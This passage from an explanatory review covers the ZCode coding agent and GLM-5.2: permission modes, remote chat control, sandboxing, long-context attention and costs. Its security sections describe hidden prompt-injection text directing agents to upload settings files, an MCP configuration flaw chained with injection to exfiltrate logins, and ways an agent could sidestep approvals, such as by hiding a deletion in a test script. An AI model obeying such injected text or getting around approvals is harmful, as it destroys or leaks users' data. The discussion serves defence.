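Copes counted the lack of custom subagents among ZCode's main weaknesses. ZCode has since partly addressed this. By November, plugins could add specialised agents, and Dragos described workflows, which the user starts with `/workflow`. The user can choose a model for each subagent in a workflow and adjust how many run at once. For example, a team could write a workflow that upgrades each folder, has a second subagent review the changes and then runs the tests. If a workflow stops because the allowance has run out, it now resumes automatically when the allowance refills.

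The subagents can use models other than GLM. MCP Directory found that GLM, Claude and DeepSeek models could work on the same task in one session. A reviewing model from another company may catch mistakes that a second copy of the same model would repeat, though MCP Directory reports no test of this.

### Worktrees and parallel changes

Subagents can safely share a folder if they only read files, but once they edit them, they can overwrite each other's work or run tests on half-finished code. ZCode's worktrees prevent this by giving each line of work a separate folder, usually with its own branch. All the folders share one repository history.

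In the online shop, the main agent could start by installing version 5 and updating the code that all parts of the shop use. It would commit this step and create three worktrees from it, for checkout, accounts and reports. If each part has twenty files and takes forty minutes, the subagents finish in forty minutes instead of two hours. This saves only time. Token use may even go up, because each subagent has to read the shared code itself.

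A new worktree contains only the files that Git tracks, so it normally lacks installed libraries and private settings. The agent has to set these up in each worktree before it can run the tests. Worktrees separate only files, so if all three test suites write to the same database, they can make one another fail.

When the subagents finish, someone has to merge their branches. In ZCode, the agent or the user can always do this with ordinary Git commands. Some products have a single command for it. ContextStream's *Working on a branch without leaving your session* describes one that merges the work and removes the worktree, and another that reverses the merge.

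Git automatically combines changes to different parts of the code. If two subagents have edited the same lines of `package.json`, the file that lists the shop's libraries, Git stops the merge and marks both versions so that someone can choose between them.

Git can't detect a conflict between two changes based on different assumptions. Suppose checkout and reports both use a shared function called `getOrders()`, which now returns version 5's new format, with the list of orders inside a field called `data`. The checkout subagent changes `getOrders()` to return just the list. The reports subagent leaves the function alone and changes its own pages to read the list from `data`. Each change works in its own worktree, and all the tests pass. Git merges them without reporting a conflict because they affect different files. The reports pages then show no orders, because the `data` field they read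 from is no longer there.

The main agent could have prevented this by deciding what `getOrders()` should return before it divided the work. It also needs to run the full test suite after the merge, because the three earlier passing runs didn't test the combined code. Parallel work therefore suits the initial search and the separate folders later on, while one agent should handle the shared functions. If most of the sixty files depend on one another, a single agent working through them in order will probably finish sooner than three agents whose changes are hard to merge.

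### Scheduled tasks

ZCode can also start work without a new message. The user sets a time and a repeat rule in a form or describes them in the chat, and the results arrive in a session. Dragos lists four templates: a summary for weekday meetings, a daily scan for risks, a Friday release brief and a Wednesday check that the documentation still matches the code. After the shop's upgrade, a team could have the agent search every Friday for new calls to `client.fetch()`, since a developer may well add one out of habit.

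Copes recommends scheduling for work that nobody needs immediately, such as checking recently changed pages for broken links. Running a task at night can also be cheaper because of the off-peak rate. The application has to be running at the scheduled time. On Linux, closing the window leaves it running in the system tray, and background tasks continue.

Idle-time tasks run when Z.ai has spare capacity, so they have no fixed schedule. They suit a job like listing the shop's outdated libraries better than a repair that has to be ready by morning, and they don't use up the subscription's allowance. Z.ai was still introducing them to subscribers in November.

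## What can the agent do without asking, and who can direct it?

If a scheduled task reaches a risky command when nobody is available to approve it, ZCode's permission mode determines whether the agent waits for an answer or goes ahead. The modes cover only the agent's own actions, so they had no effect on the repository snapshots that the application itself tried to upload until September.

### The permission modes

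The user picks a mode below the prompt box or cycles through the modes with Shift+Tab. MCP Directory listed five in July, and Dragos listed the same five in November:

| Mode | File edits | Shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Some need approval | Some need approval |
| Confirm Before Changes | Each needs approval | Each needs approval |
| Auto Edit | Run at once | Need approval |
| Plan | Wait until the user approves a plan | Wait until the user approves a plan |
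| Full Access | Run with few interruptions | Run with few interruptions |

Default is the most vaguely described mode. Both reviews call its confirmations only "balanced", so a user can't tell in advance which commands will prompt a question. It is also unclear whether new tasks start in Default, as its name suggests. In *A deep dive into ZCode*, Copes found four modes in the menu, and Default wasn't one of them. The Gomoku picture on Z.ai's product page, *ZCode*, has "Ask before changes" selected, which appears to be another name for Confirm Before Changes. It is worth checking the selector before sending the first message.

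The agent seems to need no approval to read files, even in the cautious "Ask before changes" mode. When Copes tested that mode, only the shell command prompted a request for approval. Reading can't damage a file, but whatever the agent reads goes to the model's provider, and that could include a database password stored in the project's settings file.

The reviews don't cover how the current modes treat network access or files outside the project folder. Bitdoze found that the two most cautious modes in an earlier version required approval before the agent used the network. That version still ran other companies' agents, so the finding may not apply to the ZCode Agent. A download through the terminal needs approval whenever shell commands do. Web searches and browser actions use separate tools, and it is unclear whether those need approval.

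ZCode let Copes allow a shell command once, allow that pattern for the whole project, or deny it. Patterns save clicking, but they work only if the harness interprets a command the same way as the shell that runs it. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026) describes a flaw in Roo Code, a discontinued coding agent, whose approval check could mistake a dangerous command for a harmless one that prints text. KIberblick does not report this flaw in ZCode.

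### Deleting a folder in each mode

Suppose an online shop keeps its product photos in a folder called `uploads`. Git ignores the folder, because the photos aren't part of the code. While tidying the project, the agent mistakes them for old test data and requests this command:

```
rm -rf uploads
```

On macOS and Linux, the command deletes the folder and everything in it without using the trash. Git can't restore the photos because it never recorded them.

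In Confirm Before Changes mode, ZCode shows the command and waits for the user's decision. If the user denies it, the photos aren't deleted. If the user instead allows the command pattern for the project, ZCode may run a later deletion without asking. Copes doesn't explain how broad such a pattern is.

In Auto Edit mode, the agent also has to ask, because the deletion is a shell command. But it can change files without asking, including the scripts that other commands run. It could add the deletion to the project's test script and then request `npm test`, which the user would probably approve because the command is familiar.

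Plan mode should keep the photos safe while the agent is planning, and a careful plan would mention the deletion. Since version 3.17.2, ZCode has also blocked high-risk operations in this mode. Dragos says Plan mode now works as a safety net for dangerous commands, which implies that it was a poor one before November. The review doesn't list the blocked operations, and it is unclear whether the agent must ask again about a deletion once the user has approved the plan.

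In Default mode, ZCode may or may not ask the user before running the command. In Full Access, it would most likely run the command at once. Anthropic's Claude Code still prompts the user before dangerous `rm` commands even when the user bypasses other permissions, although the user can turn that prompt off too. Neither Dragos nor Copes mentions a similar exception in ZCode.

Copes would reserve Full Access for disposable projects. Dragos recommends it, or Auto Edit, for Goals, so that the agent can keep working without interruption. During an overnight Goal, the agent would therefore ask the fewest questions when nobody is watching. A backup of `uploads` outside the project would protect the photos better than any mode, as long as the agent can't reach the backup.

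### Does ZCode use a sandbox?

A permission mode controls whether a command runs, while a sandbox limits what a running command can reach. If a sandbox confined the agent to the shop's folder, a mistyped deletion could still destroy the shop's files but not the user's family photos.

OpenAI documents such a boundary for Codex. In its recommended mode, Codex can edit files and run routine commands in the project folder, but must ask before using the internet or going outside that folder.

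Z.ai doesn't mention a sandbox on its product page, and neither Dragos nor Copes describes one. The safe assumption is that ZCode's commands run with the user's own permissions. A command could then read or delete nearly anything the user can, including documents and login keys in other folders.

Developers can check the source code for a sandbox. Other users can ask the agent to use a terminal command to create an empty file in their home folder. If the file appears, commands can write outside the project, at least in the mode they tested.

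### Directing the agent from a phone

ZCode has two features for users who are away from their desks. Remote Control shows a desktop session live on a phone, and Bot Channel lets the user message the agent from a chat app. With both, the session runs on the desktop computer, which has to stay on.

Bot Channel works with WeChat, China's main messaging app, and Feishu, a workplace chat app from ByteDance. Z.ai and Copes also list Telegram, but Dragos lists only WeChat and Feishu. The supported apps may vary by region, as they do for MiniMax's desktop agent.

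ZCode identifies a chat user by their linked account. To link Feishu, the user scans a QR code in ZCode's settings, then sends the new bot `/bind` with a pairing code. For WeChat, scanning the code signs the user in and links the account automatically. Neither Dragos nor Copes describes a password or other check on later messages, or explains how pairing works with Telegram. Remote Control also starts with a QR code and allows one phone per session. Version 3.17.2 added an account login.

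With Remote Control, the user can read the agent's responses on a phone and confirm or stop a task. Copes likes answering from a phone because an agent often stops during a long task to ask a single question, and the user might otherwise find the task blocked two hours later. It is less clear how approval requests appear in a chat. The message would need to include the full command for the user to tell `rm -rf build` from `rm -rf uploads`.

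According to Copes, a user can also start tasks, change projects, switch models and select the permission mode from the chat. Someone who took over the chat account could presumably do the same, including switching to Full Access even if the user had chosen a more cautious mode on the desktop. They could then tell the agent to send them the source code or any saved passwords it can find.

The intruder could do this only while ZCode was running, so the quickest defence is to quit the application on the desktop, then unlink the chat account. On Linux, closing the window isn't enough.

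Group chats add another risk. The bot has worked in Feishu groups since version 3.15, but Dragos doesn't explain which members can give it instructions. MiniMax warns users of its own agent to be careful with group chats and recommends chat mainly for progress checks, follow-ups and light instructions, which is sensible advice for ZCode too.

The agent sends relevant code to the model's provider, and the chat service receives any code the agent quotes in a chat message. Copes's statement that the user's code stays on the desktop machine is therefore true only of the project folder.

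### Working on another machine over SSH

SSH is a standard way to log in to another computer and run commands there. ZCode supports SSH, so the agent can work on a project stored on a company server, for example. The user logs in to an account on the server with a password or a cryptographic key, and the agent's commands should have the same rights there as that account.

Verdent, a competitor of Z.ai, advises developers to check the official documentation for the limits on what the agent can access remotely. Until then, they should assume that it can access everything its login allows. If that login is an administrator account on the server running a live online shop, one wrong deletion could take the shop offline. A separate account on a test server would limit the damage.

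SSH can also keep the agent away from personal files. In a Hacker News discussion of *ZCode* on launch day, one developer said they ran coding agents only in virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own files. They let the agents skip approvals there, but didn't trust them on a laptop even with approvals on. Another user pointed out that good desktop applications can manage agents on remote machines over SSH. The developer objected that the application itself would still run on the laptop. The repository snapshots later supported this objection.

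### Prompt injection

An attacker can influence the agent without access to the user's account. The model receives the user's request and the contents of files and web pages as parts of one long text. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent is likely to read, hoping the model will follow them.

Suppose the agent is looking up how to install a library, and the web page contains a sentence in white text on a white background. The sentence tells AI agents to upload the project's settings file to a certain address first. A person wouldn't notice it, but it could end up in the model's context with the rest of the page. The model may well ignore it, but the user can't count on that.

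Such an attack is more dangerous when the agent has both a browser and a terminal. The agent takes in text written by strangers through the browser, and it can use the terminal to read private files, delete them or send them elsewhere. The browser can also leak data without the terminal. Dragos notes that ZCode's browser plugin, which is on by default, can click buttons and fill in forms. If the agent is working in the user's own Chrome or Edge, it may also find an open email account or a company's admin page.

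Hidden instructions can reach the agent in other ways too. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, lists skills, plugins, repository files and package recommendations as untrusted content that coding agents load while using the developer's privileges. Trent recommends treating the agent itself as untrusted code that an attacker could steer.

Neither Dragos nor Copes describes a defence in ZCode designed specifically against prompt injection, and Z.ai doesn't mention one on its product page. ZCode's approval requests can stop a harmful command if the user reads them carefully, but that becomes less likely after many requests. Version 3.17.2 also started requiring explicit permission for custom command scripts and reduced what local web-page previews can access.

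Telling the agent to stay away from certain files is weak protection. *一个313MB加密包，撕开智谱等AI编程工具安全暗门* (吕, 2026) describes a serious flaw, since fixed, in ZCode's competitor Cursor. By changing a text file, a malicious agent could bypass the protection rules and read off-limits files. Keeping passwords and keys off the machine where the agent works is safer.

### A flaw in ZCode 3.11.2

In mid-October, a security advisory described a flaw in ZCode 3.11.2 that let a repository run commands without the user's approval. The flaw, CVE-2026-88755, has a severity score of 7.8 out of 10.

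A vulnerability in ZCode involved MCP servers, the programs that give the agent extra tools. A repository can include a configuration file that lists these servers. KIberblick explains that the affected version connected to every listed server as soon as the user opened the project. For servers that run on the user's own computer, ZCode ran whatever command the file contained. An attacker could therefore put a harmful command in a repository and wait for someone to open it in ZCode. Confirm Before Changes would not have prevented this, because ZCode ran the command before the agent had done anything.

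The person who found the flaw also combined it with prompt injection, using a manipulated tool description to get the agent to send a local file containing the user's ZCode login details to an outside server.

KIberblick could not tell from the advisory whether later versions fix the flaw. Dragos lists the permission changes in version 3.17.2, released about three weeks afterwards, but the list doesn't include asking the user before starting a project's MCP servers. According to 吕, Z.ai had promised in September to set up a regular process for vulnerability reports. JetBrains's coding agent, Junie CLI, had a similar flaw, and KIberblick names the version that fixes it.

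In interactive sessions, Claude Code asks before it uses MCP servers from a project's configuration file. In automated runs, it can't ask and loads them without approval.

KIberblick advises ZCode users to avoid unfamiliar repositories. Users who need to work on one can inspect its configuration in a plain text editor first, or install ZCode in a virtual machine and open the project there. Connecting to a virtual machine over SSH may not be enough, because ZCode would still run on the user's own computer.

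## How does GLM-5.2 handle a million tokens, and how does that help with a large project?

GLM-5.2 has a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, roughly five times that of its predecessor, GLM-5.1, which had about 200,000. Z.ai calls the larger window "usable" and attributes this to months of training on long programming tasks, including large implementations, automated research and performance optimisation.

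Calling the context window "usable" implies that the model can apply what the window holds. Suppose the user's rule about the online shop's mobile app is 600,000 tokens back in the conversation. A large window guarantees that the model receives the rule, but not that the model applies it while editing the checkout page. It is also harder to test whether the model applies the rule.

### The model

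GLM-5.2 is a mixture of experts, a type of model that uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. 75 of its 78 layers each have 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that picks eight of them for each token. One further expert processes every token. *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, Z.ai's page for the model files, lists 744 billion total parameters, of which 40 billion, or about 5%, are active per token. The computation per token is therefore close to that of a much smaller model, but the computer still has to hold all the experts in memory.

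Some publications, including DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, give GLM-5.2's total parameter count as 753 billion. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* traces this number to a count of the parameters in the released file, while 744 billion is the figure Z.ai announced for GLM-5, the first model in the series. The difference probably comes from an extra layer in GLM-5.2 that drafts several tokens ahead to speed up output. By the sizes SemiAnalysis lists, the experts in that layer would contain 9.7 billion parameters.

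Anyone may download GLM-5.2's weights, but few people can run them because they take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Most users who don't go through Z.ai rely on another company's servers, which don't always offer the full million-token window. On October 29, the price tracker ModelIndex counted 36 hosts in *GLM 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Cloudflare's version had a window of 262,000 tokens, a quarter of the original. A ZCode user who connects to GLM-5.2 through such a host loses most of the context window that Z.ai advertises.

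GLM-5.2 has two levels of reasoning effort, High and Max, and runs at Max unless the user or the harness chooses otherwise. The Decoder noted from Z.ai's results that High gets nearly full performance, while Max uses far more tokens for a small gain. The choice also affects how quickly the context window fills up, because GLM-5 models in coding agents keep their reasoning from earlier turns. According to Z.ai's technical report for the family, *GLM 5*, this saves them from repeating that reasoning. A hundred steps with 1,000 tokens of reasoning each would take up 100,000 tokens, which is half of GLM-5.1's window but a tenth of GLM-5.2's.

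### Why a long context is expensive

A language model connects parts of a text through attention. Each token has a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. The model compares a token's query with the key of every earlier token, and takes more information from the tokens whose keys match better. In the shop's code, attention can connect a call to `getOrders()` on the reports page with the definition of that function in a file 300,000 tokens earlier.

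The standard formula for the token at position *t* is:

```
weight(t, s) = exp(q_t · k_s / √d) / sum of exp(q_t · k_u / √d) over all u ≤ t
output(t)    = sum of weight(t, s) × v_s over all s ≤ t
```

Here *q* is the query, *k* is the key, *v* is the information the model can take from a token, and *d* is the length of the lists. The division makes the weights add up to 1.

Long texts are hard to process because the number of comparisons grows faster than the length of the text. The tenth token needs ten comparisons and the millionth needs a million, so a text of *n* tokens needs about *n*²/2. That is 20 billion comparisons for 200,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million, or 25 times the work for a text five times as long. The model repeats this work in every layer.

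A long context also takes a lot of memory. The server stores a record of each earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. The GLM-5 models compress each token's record to 576 numbers per layer, compared with 2,048 in the more common design that Z.ai used as its baseline. With 78 layers and two bytes per number, the cache for a million-token conversation still takes up about 90 gigabytes. Its size grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the number of comparisons between tokens grows faster.

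### Selecting 2,048 tokens

GLM-5.2 avoids most of the comparisons with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, named after the Chinese company that developed it. The method has two steps. A small component called the indexer first gives every earlier token a rough relevance score. The main attention then works only on the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. If *L* is the length of the text and *k* the number of selected tokens, the main attention needs this many comparisons in each layer:

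```
full attention:    L × L / 2 = 1,000,000 × 1,000,000 / 2 = 500 billion
sparse attention:  L × k     = 1,000,000 × 2,048         = 2 billion
```

The indexer selects tokens by their content rather than by how recent they are. Z.ai tried a simpler method on a small model, GLM-9B, by limiting half of its layers to the latest 4,096 tokens. On RULER, a set of artificial tests in which a model has to find and combine facts in a long text, the score at 128,000 tokens fell from 75 to 7, and considerable further training raised it only to 45. Layers limited in this way could not reach a function defined 300,000 tokens earlier, however relevant it was.

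However, the indexer still has to score every earlier token. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that its computation therefore grows with the square of the length, as in full attention, though each comparison takes much less compute. This is tolerable at 200,000 tokens, but at a million the indexers would account for most of the model's computation.

GLM-5.2 uses a method called IndexShare, in which one layer runs its indexer and the next three reuse its list of selected tokens. Each layer still calculates its own weights and takes its own information from those tokens. This works because neighbouring layers tend to select the same tokens anyway. Raschka cites a study of a related method, IndexCache, that found an overlap of 70% to 100%.

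A rough calculation shows how much the change saves. The main attention has 64 heads, which are comparisons that run side by side, and each works with lists of 256 numbers. For each pair of tokens, it needs 64 × 256 multiplications to compare them and the same number again to collect the information, or 32,768 in all. The indexer has 32 heads with lists of 128 numbers, so it needs only 4,096. The rest of the model needs about one multiplication per active parameter. For the millionth token in a text, the totals across all 78 layers are as follows:

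| Billions of multiplications | Full attention | Sparse, indexer in every layer | Sparse, with IndexShare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexers | 0 | 320 | 80 |
| Main attention | 2,560 | 5 | 5 |
| Rest of the model | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 2,600 | 365 | 125 |

IndexShare cuts the total from 365 billion to 125 billion, a factor of 2.9. Z.ai reports the same factor for a million-token context. At 200,000 tokens, the calculated factor is only 1.8, because the indexers do less work.

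The 2.9-fold reduction in computation doesn't make GLM-5.2 respond 2.9 times as fast, because servers also spend time moving data and IndexShare doesn't shrink the key-value cache in the same proportion. In the IndexCache study, a smaller model with a quarter of its indexers processed a 200,000-token text up to 1.82 times as fast and generated output up to 1.48 times as fast. The saving over full attention is also smaller in practice than the table suggests. The same calculation predicts about a sevenfold saving in attention at 128,000 tokens, but Z.ai reports a 1.5- to 2-fold reduction for long sequences.

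Z.ai also sped up the output by changing the extra layer, which drafts several tokens that the main model then checks together and accepts or rejects. In Z.ai's test, the changes raised the average number of accepted tokens from 4.56 to 5.47. IndexShare was one of these changes, but Z.ai tested it together with another, so its share of the gain is unknown.

### Training on long texts

A model doesn't learn to use a long window just because a developer raises the limit. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on progressively longer sequences:

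| Maximum length | Amount of training text |
|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 billion tokens |
| 200,000 tokens | 50 billion tokens |

Long training texts are useful only if their distant parts are related. Z.ai used books and papers, and built artificial examples by interleaving very similar texts so that the model would have to keep track of details far apart. For programming, it joined a repository's files with reports of problems and the changes that fixed them, using about ten million pairs of problem and fix. These sequences resemble an agent's work, in which a bug report at the start of the context leads to an edit much later. The final stage, at 200,000 tokens, also improved results on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

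Z.ai added sparse attention only after these stages. It first gave the indexer a short warm-up of 1,000 steps, each with 14 sequences of 202,752 tokens. It then trained the model with sparse attention on another 20 billion tokens, far fewer than the 944 billion DeepSeek had used.

Z.ai introduced IndexShare while training GLM-5.2 on sequences of 128,000 tokens, so the indexers could adapt to the layers that share their selections. GLM models represent a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers, and Z.ai slowed this rotation in GLM-5.2 to suit longer texts.

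Much less is known about how Z.ai extended the context from 200,000 to a million tokens. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* says that Z.ai has not disclosed the data and methods specific to GLM-5.2, so it is unclear how many training examples were close to a million tokens long, or whether the model learned mostly from shorter ones and has to extend what it learned to longer inputs.

### Does accuracy hold up over a million tokens?

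Z.ai describes GLM-5.2's context as "lossless", and *GLM 5* makes a similar claim about sparse attention because no earlier token becomes permanently unavailable. Although every token remains available for later steps, those that the indexer ranks below 2,048th at a given step have no direct effect on that step. The model can therefore miss information it needs, such as the one exception to a rule.

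Z.ai's measurements suggest that such losses are small at 128,000 tokens. In one comparison, it gave a GLM-5 base model with full attention and one with sparse attention the same four tests. Two were searches for planted facts, and two were question-answering tests with long contexts:

| Test at 128,000 tokens | Full attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| Several questions about planted facts | 100.0 | 100.0 |
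| Several values for one planted item | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| SQuAD, questions about a passage | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine passages | 66.3 | 63.0 |

The three-point drop on HotpotQA is the most relevant to programming, where an answer often depends on several files, but a single difference of that size is weak evidence. The perfect scores in the first row mainly show that the test was too easy to distinguish the two models.

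Longer text lowers a model's accuracy more than sparse attention does. GLM-9B, which uses full attention and so compares every pair of tokens, scored 95 on RULER at 4,000 tokens, 85 at 64,000 and 75 at 128,000. GLM-4.7-Flash, another of Z.ai's smaller models, fell from 93.0 at 32,000 tokens to 79.2 at 128,000, and a version with sparse attention fell by almost the same amount, from 93.5 to 78.9.

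Other companies' models have the same weakness. Braintrust (2026), which makes tools for evaluating AI applications, cites RULER's original test of 17 long-context models, nearly all of which lost a lot of accuracy as the text got longer. That test is older than GLM-5.2, and newer models may well do better, but the advertised size of a window is still a poor guide to how well a model recalls what is in it.

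The figures from Z.ai's smaller models don't necessarily apply to GLM-5.2 either. GLM-5.2 is far larger and had more training on long tasks, which should help. But selection is harder for its indexer at full length, because it has to pick about one token in 512 at a million tokens, compared with about one in 64 at 128,000.

Z.ai bases much of its case that GLM-5.2 can use a million-token context on three long coding benchmarks, which outside groups ran with the full window available. These results are indirect evidence. A good score shows that the model can keep a long task going, but it also depends on planning and coding skill, and an agent can finish a task without filling the window. Z.ai set a limit of 400,000 tokens for SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real repositories.

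Braintrust argues for testing recall separately because common benchmarks don't show whether a model found a fact in the supplied text or already knew it from training. A team can avoid this problem in its own project by inventing the fact. For example, it could add the comment "orders that start with 7Q are test orders" to one file and ask which orders the reports should leave out. It would put the file near the beginning, middle and end of contexts of 100,000, 400,000 and 800,000 tokens. These nine requests contain 3.9 million tokens and cost about $5.50 at GLM-5.2's launch price. If the model answers correctly when given only that file but fails in the longer contexts, the length or the surrounding code caused the failure.

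### What fits in the window?

A million tokens is about 100,000 lines of code, assuming ten tokens per line, though the true figure depends on the language and style. The code also shares the context window with instructions, tool results, reasoning and the response, which can be up to 128,000 tokens long.

If the online shop has 400 files averaging 150 lines each, its code is 60,000 lines, or 600,000 tokens. With another 30,000 tokens of instructions and 200,000 for a hundred tool calls, upgrading its library would take 830,000 tokens. GLM-5.2 has room for that and a response of the maximum permitted length. GLM-5.1 could hold only about a third of the code, even with nothing else in the window.

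Instead of loading everything, the agent can search for `client.fetch()` and open only the sixty files that call it, which come to about 90,000 tokens.

Searching fails when the agent doesn't know what to look for. The shop's reports pages get their data through `getOrders()` and never mention `client.fetch()`, so the first search would miss them. The agent would have to think to search for every use of `getOrders()` too. With the whole project in the context, the model at least has a chance to notice the connection. A language server can also find those uses, and more reliably than a model that has to notice them among 60,000 lines.

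Another drawback of loading the whole project is that the old version of each file stays in the context after the agent edits it. By the end of the upgrade, the context contains the sixty old files, with all their calls to `client.fetch()`, alongside the new code. The model has to work out which version is current, and it may need to reopen a file to check.

Loading the whole project is most useful for questions about the project as a whole, such as which parts do the same job in different ways, because these have no obvious search term. Z.ai suggests starting with a technical audit, in which GLM-5.2 maps the architecture, the main data flows and the constraints on later changes. For a change with a clear starting point, such as a misspelled label or a failing test, a search uses fewer tokens and leaves less irrelevant code in the context.

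The million-token window is useful even if the agent only searches the code. The upgrade needs 320,000 tokens: 30,000 for instructions, 90,000 for code and 200,000 for tool results. With GLM-5.2 the harness can keep the entire record, whereas with GLM-5.1 it would have to compact the conversation partway through and might lose the rule about the mobile app. For most projects, keeping the whole record probably helps more than loading every file at once.

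### What does a long context cost?

The harness resends the context with every call to the model, so a large context is a recurring expense. Fifty calls with 500,000 tokens each come to 25 million input tokens. At launch, GLM-5.2 cost $1.40 per million input tokens, $0.26 for cached input and $4.40 for output. Without caching, the input for those fifty calls would cost $35.

Caching makes a large difference. If the first call is new and the other 49 repeat it exactly, the input costs $0.70 plus $6.37, or $7.07. The table compares this with an agent that uses search and keeps its context at 120,000 tokens. The credits are those of the GLM Coding Plan at the peak rates for GLM-5.3:

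| Fifty calls, input only | 500,000 tokens per call | 120,000 tokens per call |
|---|---|---|
| Total input | 25 million tokens | 6 million tokens |
| Price without caching | $35.00 | $8.40 |
| Price with perfect caching | $7.07 | $1.70 |
| Credits without caching | 17,250 | 4,140 |
| Credits with perfect caching | 4,510 | 1,082 |

Real costs lie somewhere in between, because each call adds some new text and a cache normally covers only the opening stretch of a request that matches the previous one. If the harness removes an old test result near the start, the provider may have to reprocess everything after it at full price. Adding text at the end preserves the cache, which is one reason to leave old material in the context even when the agent no longer needs it.

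Subscribers pay a fixed fee but have two limits, one for every five hours and one for the week:

| Plan | Credits per five hours | Credits per week |
|---|---|---|
| Lite | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Pro | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| Max | 28,000 | 140,000 |

The task with 500,000 tokens per call would exceed Lite's five-hour allowance even with perfect caching. It would still need 2,255 credits outside peak hours, when the charge is halved. At peak times, it would also use 45% of the weekly allowance. If the task stops until the allowance refills, the provider may delete the cache in the meantime, and the next call would then use 345 credits instead of 85. Lite subscribers can use the million-token window, but not for many calls in a row.

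Z.ai's plans now start at $18 a month. A Lite subscriber could run such a task about nine times a month at peak times. The same runs would cost about $64 at the pay-as-you-go price, so the subscription is good value for people who can tolerate the pauses.

Z.ai has kept its price per token stable as its models have changed. Its earlier price list, *Pricing*, had the same three rates for GLM-5.1, so the larger window did not raise the price per token. GLM-5.4 also launched at its predecessor's price when Z.ai opened it to pay-as-you-go customers on December 2, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). Other hosts can be cheaper. For example, the French AI company Mistral charges $0.14 per million cached tokens for GLM-5.4, which would reduce the $7.07 in the example to $4.13.

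### What changed with GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4?

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so it keeps the same context window and sparse attention. It uses fewer tokens per task, though, so more work fits in the window. On Z.ai's private coding benchmark, GLM-5.3 wrote about 75,000 tokens per task at Max effort, compared with 96,000 for GLM-5.2.

TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported that GLM-5.4 also keeps the million-token window, but the model uses a different design, which Z.ai calls a Loop Transformer. A group of layers runs more than once for each token and refines its earlier result, according to a company post quoted in Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026). GLM-5.4 runs 28 layers of the GLM-5 base model twice, which adds processing steps while keeping about the same 750 billion parameters. Mistral's page lists 750 billion as the number of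 active parameters, but that must be the total.

According to *Zhipu Ships GLM-5.4, a Loop Transformer Coding Model With Vision* (Faisal, 2026), GLM-5.4's second pass reuses the key-value cache and selected tokens from the first, so it needs little extra memory or work from the indexers. Without this reuse, long contexts could have required much more computation. If GLM-5.4 otherwise matches GLM-5.2, then by the earlier calculation the second pass adds about 36% to the work for a short text but only 13% for the millionth token, where the indexers account for most of the total. Subscribers also get 50% more weekly use of GLM-5.4 than they had of GLM-5.3. Z.ai published no benchmark results for the model when it launched on November 23, so the second pass's effect on recall was unknown then.

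To use the full window in Claude Code, subscribers have to select a separate version called `glm-5.4[1m]`. Other companies that host the model often offer the full size. *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), ModelIndex's list from December 3, includes several hosts with a window of 1.05 million tokens.

GLM-5.3-Flash, the default model for ZCode's built-in subagents, differs more from GLM-5.2. It has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active, and combines sparse attention with linear attention, according to Doubleword, a company that hosts it. Linear attention condenses the earlier text into a running summary of fixed size, so the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the text's length, but the summary can lose details. When Z.ai converted half the layers of GLM-9B to linear attention, the RULER score at 128,000 tokens fell from 75 to between 64 and 67, depending on the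 version.

That experiment modified an existing small model, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.3-Flash has the same problem. But subagents often do the bulk reading in a large project. If a search covers hundreds of files and one missed line could break the shop, it is worth giving the same assignment to a subagent running on GLM-5.4 and comparing the two lists.

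## How well does it work, and how much of that is due to the agent?

GLM-5.2 came close to the best coding models in the summer of 2026, and GLM-5.3 came closer. The ZCode Agent's contribution is much less clear, because Z.ai measured both models in other harnesses, and reviewers usually compare ZCode with a different model in a different harness.

### GLM-5.2's scores in other harnesses

Z.ai published its results for GLM-5.2 in June on the model card, the page that describes a model and its files. *GLM-5.2-FP8*, the card for a compressed version, also gives the settings for most of the tests. It lists several harnesses, but not ZCode.

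Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives an agent tasks in a terminal, such as building a program or repairing a server's settings, and checks the outcome automatically. GLM-5.2 scored 81.0% in Terminus-2, a simple harness from the benchmark's developers. Many pages repeat this score without adding evidence. *GLM-5.2*, a proposal to add the score to the model's Hugging Face page, notes that it comes from Z.ai's card, not a new run.

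SWE-bench Pro gives an agent problems from real repositories, which it must solve by changing the code so that the project's tests pass. GLM-5.2 solved 62.1% of them using OpenHands, an open-source harness, and instructions that Z.ai wrote for the test. In *ZCode vs Claude Code*, Joshi (2026) treats this score and Claude Opus 4.8's 69.2% as rough guides because both come from the companies, not from the benchmark's standardised runs.

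DeepSWE has 113 software engineering tasks. Its leaderboard runs every model in mini-swe-agent, a deliberately basic harness, so that the choice of harness doesn't affect the ranking. According to *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*, a Hacker News post from June, GLM-5.2 solved 44%, plus or minus two points. This roughly confirms Z.ai's own figure of 46.2% in the same harness.

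PostTrainBench measures how well an agent can improve four language models by training them further, using seven benchmarks to test the results. In Code Arena WebDev, people vote on web pages built by different models. Willison was impressed that GLM-5.2 placed second there, because it can't process images and so can't see the pages it builds.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best rival score in summer 2026 | Harness | Effort | Who ran GLM-5.2 |
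|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0% | 85.0% (Claude Opus 4.8) | Terminus-2 | Not stated; Max is the default | Z.ai |
| SWE-bench Pro | 62.1% | 69.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) | OpenHands | Not stated; Max is the default | Z.ai |
| DeepSWE | 44% | 67% (GPT-5.5) | mini-swe-agent | Max | DeepSWE leaderboard |
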